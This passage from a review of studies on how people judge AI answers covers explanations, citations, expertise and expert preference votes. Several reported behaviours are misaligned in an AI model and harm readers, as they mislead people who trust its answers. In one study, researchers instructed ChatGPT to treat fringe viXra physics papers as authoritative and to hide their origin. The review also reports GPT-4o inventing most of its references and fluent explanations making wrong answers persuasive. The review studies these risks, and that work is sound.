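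The most likely reason explanations made wrong answers more convincing is that they read as well as the explanations for right answers. Without sources, people rated how well the reply justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when Theta was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. This fits the idea that people judge an explanation by its fluency, though Kim and colleagues didn't compare fluent explanations with clumsy ones. Explanations also discouraged further questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6% when it included one. This drop in questions may matter more than the small rise in agreement for scientists, who often check an answer by asking about it.

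Sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants got 37.0% of the questions right if they opened a source and 24.2% if they did not. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. The links were also all real and mostly accurate, and invented references would presumably not have helped.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. In one case, Theta's answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at just under half. Even when the explanation contradicted a wrong answer in this way, people agreed with the answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in 3 of the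 12 wrong explanations, so those three questions may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Bad reasoning for the same answer

In all of these experiments, wrong answers came with reasoning for wrong answers, so none separates the quality of the reasoning from the correctness of the conclusion. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Seeing the Reasoning* by preparing both sound and flawed reasoning for the same answer. Their 68 participants, who all had university degrees, each looked at six factual questions. One was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the AI answered that it isn't. The flawed reasoning began by placing Miami in California, but still reached that answer by noting that Miami lies on the Atlantic.

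People accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They also rated the information as slightly more trustworthy when the reasoning was sound (4.09 against 3.81 out of 5). Flawed reasoning therefore reduces acceptance and trust somewhat when the conclusion stays the same. Several participants said they were put off by reasoning that didn't match the answer, even when the answer seemed right.

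The effect may be small because the questions were easy. Anyone who knows where Miami is should accept the answer however badly the AI argues for it. A scientist doesn't already know the answer to an open research question, and may rely more on the argument. But the flaws in the AI's arguments were also more obvious than many in real scientific answers, which would tend to make the effect larger. So it's hard to guess how big the effect would be for a chemist reading about chemistry.

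A single sentence about the AI's confidence affected whether people accepted an answer at least as much as the reasoning did. Sun and colleagues ended some of the reasoning with a statement that the AI was confident, some with a statement that it was unsure, and some with neither. People accepted 96% of the confident answers, 91% of those with no statement and 84% of the unsure ones. The researchers paired the statements equally with sound and flawed reasoning, so the statements didn't indicate which reasoning was better.

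### Longer explanations and apparent effort

Length can also persuade people without informing them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people estimated the probability that an AI's answer to an exam-style multiple-choice or trivia question was right. The AIs were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

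With the AIs' ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong. The researchers measured this as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were right, most of which the explanations didn't convey to readers.

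In a second set of experiments, 179 of the participants saw explanations of different lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third kind, of about nine words, gave the answer and how sure the AI was, but no reasons. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with no reasons, and most confident in those with long ones. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones didn't improve, at 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. The statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

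These readers mostly couldn't have answered the questions themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they followed the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right in 39% of those cases. A specialist would have more knowledge to check a long explanation against, and might use the extra detail to find a mistake.

Two other experiments give little support to the idea that people trust longer explanations because they look like the result of more work. Longer explanations usually also contain more reasons, which could account for the trust instead. Sun and colleagues kept the text the same but made some of the reasoning appear after a delay, as if the AI had needed time to think. The delay made no significant difference to trust or acceptance, though with only 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest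 effect.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied a much larger sample of 752 people. Some saw three lines of reasoning that all led to the AI's recommendation, and others saw only the first. The two groups agreed with the AI about equally often, and more often than people who saw no reasoning. Perhaps readers mainly notice whether there is an argument, and give less credit for how much work seems to have gone into it.

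### Knowing something the AI doesn't

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when a person has information that the AI lacks. Participants played hiring managers and decided whether to hire each of 40 invented candidates, first alone and then after seeing the AI's recommendation. A formula determined the right decision from the candidate's education, experience and personality fit, with the most weight on fit. Participants saw only education and experience for the first 20 candidates. For the last 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it.

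| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, extra information | Rise in accuracy from the extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People in every group used what they knew, which made them much more accurate. But those who could read the AI's reasoning deferred to the AI more, even though the reasoning couldn't include the most important fact, and they gained 2 to 3 points less from knowing that fact. "Crowds out" is a strong term for this, since they kept more than four-fifths of the benefit. They may also have gained less partly because they started higher. Following the AI was a good strategy for the first 20 candidates, and seeing its reasoning slightly encouraged people to do so.

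Scientists often have relevant information that an AI lacks. A chemist may know that one batch of a reagent was contaminated, or that a colleague tried the proposed method last year and failed. An AI can write a coherent argument without either fact, and the chemist will see no sign in it that they are missing. However, a hiring game with three numbers is very different from laboratory work. Chen and colleagues point out that confidence in their own knowledge might protect experts, or that an AI that uses the language of their field might sway them more easily.

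### Passages or verdicts

If written reasoning persuades people too easily, one alternative is to show them the evidence and let them decide. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on 162 people. Each person checked 15 details, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science news articles about threatened animals. About 30% were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

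| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements correct | Details accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy are small and not statistically significant, but they conceal a large difference in the kinds of mistakes people made. Let H be the share of right details that a group accepted and F the share of wrong ones. Then

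details accepted = 0.7H + 0.3F

judgements correct = 0.7H + 0.3(1 − F)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives F = (accepted − correct + 0.3) ÷ 0.6. For the AI explanations, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 60%. It is about 26% for the full article and 19% for the paragraphs. People with an AI explanation therefore accepted more than twice as many errors as either other group. They offset this by accepting about 98% of the right details, compared with 91% for the full article and 84% for the paragraphs.

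These averages imply a d′ of between 1.8 and 2.0 for all three groups. The AI explanations hardly changed how well people could tell right from wrong, and mainly made them more likely to say yes. The groups differed mostly on details that summarised or listed several things, such as a study's main finding. For simple facts, such as a location, all three groups were about equally accurate.

Irons and colleagues made the AI explanations seem unusually authoritative. They told participants that a different AI would check each detail and explain whether it was correct, but they had actually asked that AI to justify the detail. Its explanations still sometimes flagged wrong details. An AI asked to find errors would presumably have misled people less. Participants reported no more trust in the explanations than other groups did in the paragraphs or articles, but they reported more trust in the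 AI that had extracted the details (5.4 out of 7, against 4.3 and 4.1 in the other groups).

People may be tempted to read an explanation instead of the evidence because it's faster. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people took about one minute to judge a claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with the Wikipedia passages. Those given both took as long as those given only the passages and were not clearly more accurate.

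Making the evidence easier to reach may reduce this temptation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check, with two evidence documents one click away in the same window. Some people also saw an explanation of the AI's verdict or of its uncertainty, while others saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Both documents were opened for every claim by 64% of participants. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the links led to outside websites, people opened a source only about a quarter of the time.

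With the evidence so close, the explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdict. People used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, so they told the two apart much better than people in Kim and colleagues' study did. But the tasks differed, because the alternative to using the verdict in Warren and colleagues' experiment was to "do more research", which commits a person to less than giving a different answer. People also checked less when they had an explanation. Between 55% and 57% of them opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those without one.

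### When an explanation exposes the error

Some researchers have argued that explanations should reduce over-reliance because they give readers something to check. A person who can't test a conclusion may still be able to test one of the steps. For example, someone who doesn't know what share of South Americans live in Brazil can still check the step that divides Brazil's 213 million people by the continent's 430 million.

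Several results support this. In Si and colleagues' experiment, when people with only a one-sided explanation rejected a wrong verdict, the most common reason (40.7%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation, for example, called a claim false and then listed facts that confirmed it. Sun and colleagues' participants accepted fewer answers when the reasoning was flawed, and some said that separate steps let them see where an answer went wrong. Palod and colleagues' results for reasoning traces also support it, if the improvement in discrimination is real.

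The same experiments suggest that explanations increase overall agreement with wrong answers unless many of them contain an obvious contradiction. In Kim and colleagues' data, people agreed with wrong answers 73.2% of the time without an explanation, averaged over replies with and without sources. A consistent explanation raised this to 83.3%, and a contradictory one lowered it to 69.7%. If s is the share of wrong explanations that contain a contradiction, explanations do no net harm on wrong answers when 83.3 − 13.6s = 73.2, or s = 0.74. Only a quarter of the wrong explanations had an obvious contradiction, far below the three-quarters needed. This estimate is rough because it depends on three questions, and it leaves out the benefit of explanations when the AI is right.

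Better models probably contradict themselves less often, so the errors that remain in their explanations will tend to be ones that only a reader who knows the subject can find. A wrong boundary condition or an unsuitable control group doesn't contradict anything else in the text. The explanation still helps a reader who recognises such an error, because she can reject the answer without redoing the work.

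## What expertise changes, and where it stops helping

An expert may resist a persuasive wrong answer because she knows something that shows it is wrong, or just because she is less willing to take advice. The difference matters because reluctance to take advice would also make her reject some right answers. The experiments with members of the public can't distinguish these explanations, but a few studies compare people who differ in how much they know or how much they think they know.

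### Laypeople, medical students and doctors

The most direct comparison comes from dermatology. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025 preprint; published in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians.

The laypeople looked at 12 photos and judged whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image-recognition model helped them and was right about 10 of the 12. Some saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also got a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

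| What laypeople saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when it was wrong. They therefore improve overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5)).

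The losses look larger than the gains partly because laypeople, who were right 69.7% of the time on their own, had more right answers to lose than mistakes to correct. If that rate was the same for both kinds of photo, written explanations corrected about 44% of their mistakes (13.4 ÷ 30.3) and turned about 30% of their right answers into wrong ones (21.1 ÷ 69.7).

The doctors had the much harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photo, and the AI was right about 79% of the time. Their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without the AI and about 33% with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whichever explanation they saw. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from Xu's department, Xu says that an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows, while someone with less experience may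 treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

That is plausible, but accuracy is a poor test of it here. A doctor who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice without changing her accuracy. If doctors were also right 11.5% of the time on these photos, copying the AI every time could have lowered their accuracy by at most 11.5 points.

The doctors also passed up a lot of good advice. Anyone who always put the AI's prediction first would have been right about 79% of the time. The doctors' first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, and their full list of three contained the right answer only about 60%of the time. Some of their apparent resistance to the AI's mistakes may therefore have been a general reluctance to follow it.

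In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians did best with an AI prediction and no explanation. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with a written explanation, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Written explanations did help them judge how far to trust their own diagnoses. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI.

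Laypeople and doctors did different tasks, so Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers called people deferential if they were right only in cases that the AI also got right. After adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential people was about 7 percentage points higher among students than doctors.

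This label also applies to people who don't know the answer. The AI was wrong in two or three of each doctor's cases. A doctor who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would get both wrong 78% of the time (0.885²) if there were two, and all three wrong 69% of the time if there were three. Students may have looked more deferential partly because they knew less dermatology.

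Doctors seemed less resistant to the AI's answer when they saw it before forming their own. Among those who got written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. But the study split 153 doctors across eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to about four people. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy for doctors or laypeople.

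### Knowing which papers to ignore

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that professional scientists know what not to read. They learn this from years of contact with colleagues, so they can dismiss fringe work without much deliberation.

To show what happens without that knowledge, the team set up two versions of ChatGPT to answer questions using fringe physics. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, an online archive of alternative views, many by people who can write a standard scientific paper. They instructed the chatbot to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references that led back to viXra. The setup needed no retraining, and choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic.

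The two topics were gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that describes the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists can measure the constant, but no accepted theory predicts its value. When the team asked whether a deeper law could explain the value, the altered chatbot answered yes and listed ten derivations, based on ideas such as packed spheres, knots in spacetime and the golden ratio. Two physicists on the team scored the answers to 11 questions for correctness, giving ordinary ChatGPT between 6 and 10 out of 10 and the altered versions between 0 and 2.

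The team didn't test any outside readers. The non-physicists on the team say they couldn't have told the difference without help. This is surprising for Collins, who has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers and has twice passed as one in tests. The physicists had also chosen the fringe papers and written the questions, so they probably knew which answers they were marking.

A careful outsider could have found two problems in the answer. The ten derivations rest on unrelated ideas, which makes them rivals, but the chatbot presented them as agreeing. One of them also gives 1/136.85, while the measured value is about 1/137.036. Physicists know that value far too precisely for the gap to be experimental error. An outsider would have to work through the answer to notice these problems, whereas a specialist would know straight away that her field doesn't accept any of the derivations.

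Specialists also know what their instruments can do. Collins and colleagues asked several ordinary AI models to write up a supposed discovery by LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, of a ten-solar-mass neutron star spiralling into a 1,000-solar-mass black hole. Only one or two models noticed that neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO couldn't have identified the system because the signal's frequency would be too low. An outsider could look up the mass limit if she thought to question it, but the frequency problem would be much harder to find.

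This kind of knowledge doesn't extend far. Collins and colleagues describe a scientist's expertise as a narrow crevasse, and think she relies on reputation for most of what lies outside it and even much of what lies inside. An AI's answer may give her little reputation to rely on, because it can combine good and bad papers in the same confident prose.

### Thinking of yourself as an expert

People who consider themselves experts accept less advice, even when it is good. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, a study of an AI that sometimes declines to answer. Their 455 online participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They picked an option, read any advice the AI gave and could then change their minds. The AI advised some participants on every decision, while others got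 no advice on two randomly chosen decisions and were told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help.

The "experts" were the roughly one quarter of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, not finance professionals. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
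|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Occasionally withholding advice made self-rated experts more receptive to the advice they did get. It seemed to make everyone else less receptive, but that decrease was small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant.

Experts seem to have stayed interested when the AI sometimes declined to advise them. When their own answer was wrong and the AI always advised, the share who accepted its correction fell from 56.7% early in the session to 41.4% later. When it sometimes declined, the share rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to lower mental effort, since experts found the tasks less demanding when the AI sometimes declined. But they estimate that lower effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 points, out of a total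 rise of 15, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

Participants' actual accuracy didn't predict how they reacted to the silences, although a handful of questions measures accuracy only roughly. The AI's advice was always sound, so the study shows that people who think highly of their own knowledge turn down good advice, but not whether they are better at spotting bad advice. Rejecting the AI's advice was sometimes harmless, because each decision had two good options and the AI sometimes recommended the one the person hadn't chosen. A real system would presumably decline to answer when it was unsure, so an expert could learn something from its silences about the answers it did give.

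Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did test bad advice, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants, most of them psychology undergraduates, answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer in some groups and always for the wrong answer in others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often it persuaded the participant in that conversation.

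| Participant's own answer to the fifth question | Right answers revealed after each conversation? | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

When participants didn't find out the right answers, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (38% versus 48%, a gap that could be due to chance). Even participants who did find out often followed the bad adviser if they were unsure of their own answer. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them took its advice in the final conversation. Scientists rarely get such prompt feedback, so they are closer to the participants who got none.

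Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject got more of its questions right before talking to the adviser, but they were no harder to persuade. This is weak evidence about real experts, since only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire measuring this trait.

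### Being an expert and being able to verify an answer

Being an expert is a matter of what someone knows about a field. Being able to verify an answer also depends on the question, the evidence available and the time she has. A simple model shows why researchers need to keep the two apart. Suppose a reader can verify a share *v* of the answers she sees, and her checks are always correct. She accepts a share *a* of the remaining answers without being able to tell which are right. Then

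right answers accepted = v + (1 − v)a

wrong answers accepted = (1 − v)a

The difference between the two is *v*, her ability to verify. Her general willingness to take advice, *a*, raises or lowers both by the same amount. Here are three invented readers:

| Reader | v | a | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 60% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Trusting outsider | 5% | 80% | 81% | 76% |
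| Sceptical outsider | 5% | 20% | 24% | 19% |

Sceptical outsiders would score as well as specialists in a study that used only wrong answers, and trusting outsiders would do so in a study that used only right answers, as the finance experiment did.

Jones and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of *v*. They calculated how often the AI adviser would persuade people with different levels of confidence in their first answer. It would persuade people who were 50% sure 83% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, so *v* is about 1%. For people who were 90% sure, the figures were 77% and 60%, so *v* is about 17%. The surer people told good advice from bad more reliably, but they still accepted most of the bad advice.

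An expert may be unable to verify an answer just outside her specialty. The doctors in the dermatology study weren't dermatologists, and they could rarely name the right condition from a photo. They also couldn't examine the patient or ask about symptoms, so even a dermatologist might have been unsure about some of the cases.

Conversely, people with no special knowledge can verify some answers. Jones and colleagues asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day is half as big as on day 10. The answer has to be day 9, because the starter doubles once more after that. When the researchers told the AI to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations, compared with 8% of all conversations in which it argued for a wrong answer.

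An expert can sometimes verify an answer she couldn't have produced herself. Mathematicians hadn't found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but they could check the AI's in minutes. In contrast, a physicist may be able to do a long calculation herself but not check it quickly. Answers beyond an expert's own abilities are most worrying when they are also slow to check, because she then has to judge them by the same cues an outsider would use.

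An expert who could verify an answer may still lack the time, like many of the PaperTrail participants, or may not think to check, like the NASA scientists who overlooked invented citations. None of these experiments varied how much time people had.

Experts can avoid some of these problems by working out their own answer before they read the AI's, as Xu and colleagues recommend for clinicians. This works only as well as the expert's first answer, and people can be very sure of a wrong one. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers chose questions that people find hard, so scientists would probably do better in their own fields, though the questions they take to an AI are often hard too.

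## What scientists prefer when they compare literature-based answers

Most of the experiments described above scored answers as right or wrong. Many questions that scientists ask about the literature can't be scored this way, because a good answer summarises evidence that supports different conclusions. Researchers who study such questions usually show an expert two answers and ask which is better. The votes show what scientists value in an answer, which is related to trust but not the same.

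### True answers that are still poor

Cuprates, a family of copper-based ceramics, conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures up to about −140 °C, which is very warm for a superconductor. Physicists have studied them since 1986 and still disagree about why they do this. One proposal involves a quantum critical point, where a material would switch between two phases at absolute zero as its composition changes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) asked six AI systems what evidence supports this proposal. A panel of physicists listed ten lines of evidence a full answer should mention. The best responses covered only a few of them, so a reader could misjudge how strong the case is even if every sentence in the response were true.

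The panel also asked about pairing symmetry, which describes how the binding between paired electrons varies with direction. Google's NotebookLM, a tool that answers questions from documents the user supplies, correctly reported that most of the evidence supports a pattern called d-wave. But it also cited neutron scattering as evidence, though neutron scattering doesn't measure pairing symmetry and none of the references mentioned it. It presented early evidence for a different pattern in some cuprates without explaining that later papers in its own library had revised that conclusion. Two of the answer's references weren't about cuprates.

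If an answer reaches a good conclusion with bad support, a single correctness score would hide one or the other. A researcher could check each claim separately, but this wouldn't catch an answer that gives evidence for only one theory. Scoring coverage and balance requires deciding what belongs in the answer, and specialists may disagree about that.

### How votes become estimates

Pairwise voting does not require a reference answer. The largest collection of such votes from scientists is in *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A researcher enters a question, and a search program retrieves up to 30 relevant passages from papers. Two randomly chosen AI models each use the same passages to write an answer with citations. The researcher then votes for one answer, a tie or "both bad".

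The first phase involved 102 researchers in the natural sciences, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training. The platform gathered 20,832 votes in its first eight months. When a second expert from a similar field judged 400 of the pairs, the two agreed 82% of the time. Researchers who judged the same pair again at least two weeks later repeated their own verdict 94% of the time. (The best AI judge matched the researchers' votes only 65.1% of the time.)

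A simple count of wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and assumes that

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

This means that the odds multiply. If voters prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if no voter has compared A with C. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

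Rankings of this kind usually score models on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. OpenAI's o3 led the SciArena ranking in January 2026 with 1,151 points. Claude 4.1 Opus was second with 1,126, a gap at which o3 should win about 54% of direct comparisons between the two. Against the lowest-ranked model, at 830 points, o3 should win 86%.

The same equation can estimate the effect of a feature such as length. The researcher adds a term, γ × (difference in length), to the difference in strength. If γ is positive, longer answers win more often than expected from the strengths of the two models. This separates a preference for long answers from a preference for better models, which may also write longer answers.

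### Citations and length in the SciArena votes

Zhao and colleagues compared their estimates of γ with those from Search Arena, a similar platform for general web searches.

| Feature of the answer | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | +0.039 | +0.209 |
| More citations that support the text | +0.155 | +0.29 |
| More citations that are irrelevant to the text or contradict it | −0.154 | +0.27 |
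| Greater length | +0.141 | +0.33 |

These effects are modest. With a value of 0.155, one more unit of the feature raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 54%. Search Arena users favoured extra citations about as much when the citations were irrelevant as when they were relevant, whereas SciArena's researchers seem to have penalised irrelevant ones (third row).

That is some evidence that scientists judge citations by their content, but the voters may not have opened the papers. An AI model, o4-mini, decided which citations supported the text. An answer based on a misunderstanding of the question will probably have other faults besides irrelevant citations, and a voter could reject it for those alone. The third row also combines irrelevant citations with contradictory ones, so it can't show how strongly researchers react when a paper contradicts the sentence that cites it.

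The researchers' complaints are consistent with a concern for substance. Zhao and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a voter had called both answers bad or had rejected one from a top-three model. The common problems were failing to answer the question, conflicting with the cited papers, lacking detail, misunderstanding technical terms and incoherent structure. Only incoherent structure is mainly about the argument. The platform also removed reasoning traces, so the voters never saw them.

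### More sources, fewer citations

Answers that cite more papers usually contain more citations, so the number of citations is easy to confuse with the range of papers cited. In August 2026, Hou, Daumé and colleagues separated the two in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes that had a clear winner and citations in both answers. Their statistical model estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant, and accounted for differences between the AI models, subjects and types of question.

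They measured variety with the Shannon index,

variety = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of an answer's citations that go to a particular source. Suppose an answer has eight citations. If it cites four papers twice each, its variety is 2. If it cites one paper five times and three others once each, its variety is about 1.55, because one paper dominates. An answer that cites the same four papers four times each has 16 citations, but its variety is still 2.

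The table shows how the chance of winning changes, in percentage points, when an answer's lead over its rival in one feature grows by one standard deviation.

| Feature | Change in chance of winning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources | +1.8 | +0.1 to +3.5 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −5.3 to −1.8 |
| Unique content | +4.2 | +1.0 to +7.4 |
| Length | −1.2 | −3.4 to +1.0 |
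| Age of sources | +0.7 | −0.3 to +1.7 |

Researchers therefore preferred answers that drew on a wider range of papers without citing them repeatedly. Repeated citations add clutter but no evidence. An answer that gained one standard deviation in both variety of papers and number of citations would be just under 2 points less likely to win. The evidence for the preference for variety is weak, since the interval nearly reaches zero.

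Unique content is the share of an answer's meaning that the other answer doesn't cover, as estimated by a language model. It had the largest effect, and it may explain why the two analyses disagree about length. Zhao and colleagues found a mild preference for longer answers, while Hou and colleagues found none once they held unique content constant. Perhaps voters liked long answers for their extra points. However, the measure doesn't depend on whether those points are true, so a finding that the AI had invented would also count.

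Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis on 169 comparisons from another dataset, ResearchQA, where annotators with PhD-level training judged answers by two AI models. The annotators again preferred varied sources (+11.7 points) and disliked extra citations (−6.5). They also marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list (−10.1). But here length had by far the largest effect (+21.4), and unique content had no effect. The preference for varied sources over repeated citations therefore appeared in both groups of experts, while the evidence on length is contradictory.

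All of these are correlations. Nobody added or removed citations from an otherwise identical answer to see whether the votes changed.

### Evaluators who wanted more citations

A different voting platform appeared to produce the opposite result. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes ScienceArena, where PhD students and faculty members compare the output of AI research systems without knowing which system produced it. In its literature-review category, answers with more citations consistently did better, even when they discussed each paper only briefly. Answers that cited fewer papers but interpreted them more deeply often lost. *OmniScientist* attributes this to a visual bias, in which a page full of references looks authoritative.

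The task probably accounts for some of the difference. A literature review is supposed to cover a field, so an answer with only five references, like a losing answer in the paper's example, arguably fails. SciArena's users mostly asked for something else. They wanted a concept explained in about a third of their questions, and asked the AI to find papers in fewer than 5%.

The range of citation counts also matters. SciArena gives both models the same 30 passages, so neither can win by finding more papers. Research systems that search for their own papers can differ much more in how many they cite, and a longer reference list may indicate a more thorough search. Citing 30 sources instead of five could improve an answer a lot, but citing the same papers 60 times instead of 30 makes it harder to read.

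*OmniScientist* also reports no effect sizes and didn't separate the number of citations from their variety or the answer's length. If the answers with the most citations also drew on the most papers, its evaluators may have wanted the same thing as SciArena's. However, they disliked citations clustered in a single paragraph and preferred references spread evenly through the text. The claim of a visual bias is plausible, but a reasonable preference for coverage could explain the same votes.

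### When experts preferred an AI's answer to an expert's

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in February 2026) compared an AI system with human specialists, which votes between two AIs can't do. The system searches 45 million open-access papers and drafts an answer from the passages it finds. It then critiques and revises the draft, searching again if something is missing, and finally checks the citations.

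Sixteen scientists from fields including computer science, physics and biomedicine compared AI answers with 108 answers written by PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. The writers had more than three years' experience and relevant publications, and spent about an hour on each answer. The table shows how often the scientists preferred the AI's answer. The remaining votes include ties as well as preferences for the human expert's answer.

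| System | Preferred to the expert's answer |
|---|---|
| OpenScholar with a small model trained for the task | 51% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% |
| GPT-4o alone | 32% |

The last two rows use the same language model, so fluent writing can't explain much of the result. OpenScholar also gave the model papers to work from and made it revise. Ignoring ties, the odds are 70 to 30 for OpenScholar with GPT-4o and 32 to 68 for GPT-4o alone. The ratio of these odds is about 5 to 1, so if the Bradley-Terry model holds, we would expect scientists to prefer the version with papers 83% of the time in a direct comparison.

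Asai and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's poor results to limited coverage. GPT-4o also made up 78% to 90% of its references when asked to cite recent literature, which could have lost it votes if the scientists looked them up. The effects of these two weaknesses can't be separated in this comparison, because access to papers fixes both.

OpenScholar's answers were also much longer than the human experts'. One version averaged 1,447 words and the other 706, compared with 424 for the experts, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'*. Longer answers have room for more papers and detail, and some readers may also take length as a sign of effort. To test the effect of length, the team shortened some of the GPT-4o version's answers to roughly the length of the experts' and asked for new judgements. Scientists preferred the shortened answer or called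 a tie about three-quarters of the time.

That figure includes ties, so it isn't directly comparable with the original 70%, but it suggests that length wasn't the main reason for the preference. Coverage could still explain it, because a system that has gathered material from many papers can keep the most important points when it shortens its answer, whereas a person who had an hour may have found fewer points. This fits the SciArena result that unique content mattered more than length.

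The human answers also weren't the best that experts could write, since a specialist with a week would presumably do better than a postdoc with an hour. The result is still useful to a scientist deciding whether to ask an AI or a busy colleague, but the team warns that such systems can't fully automate synthesizing scientific literature (Nature Asia, 2026).

### A panel of superconductivity specialists

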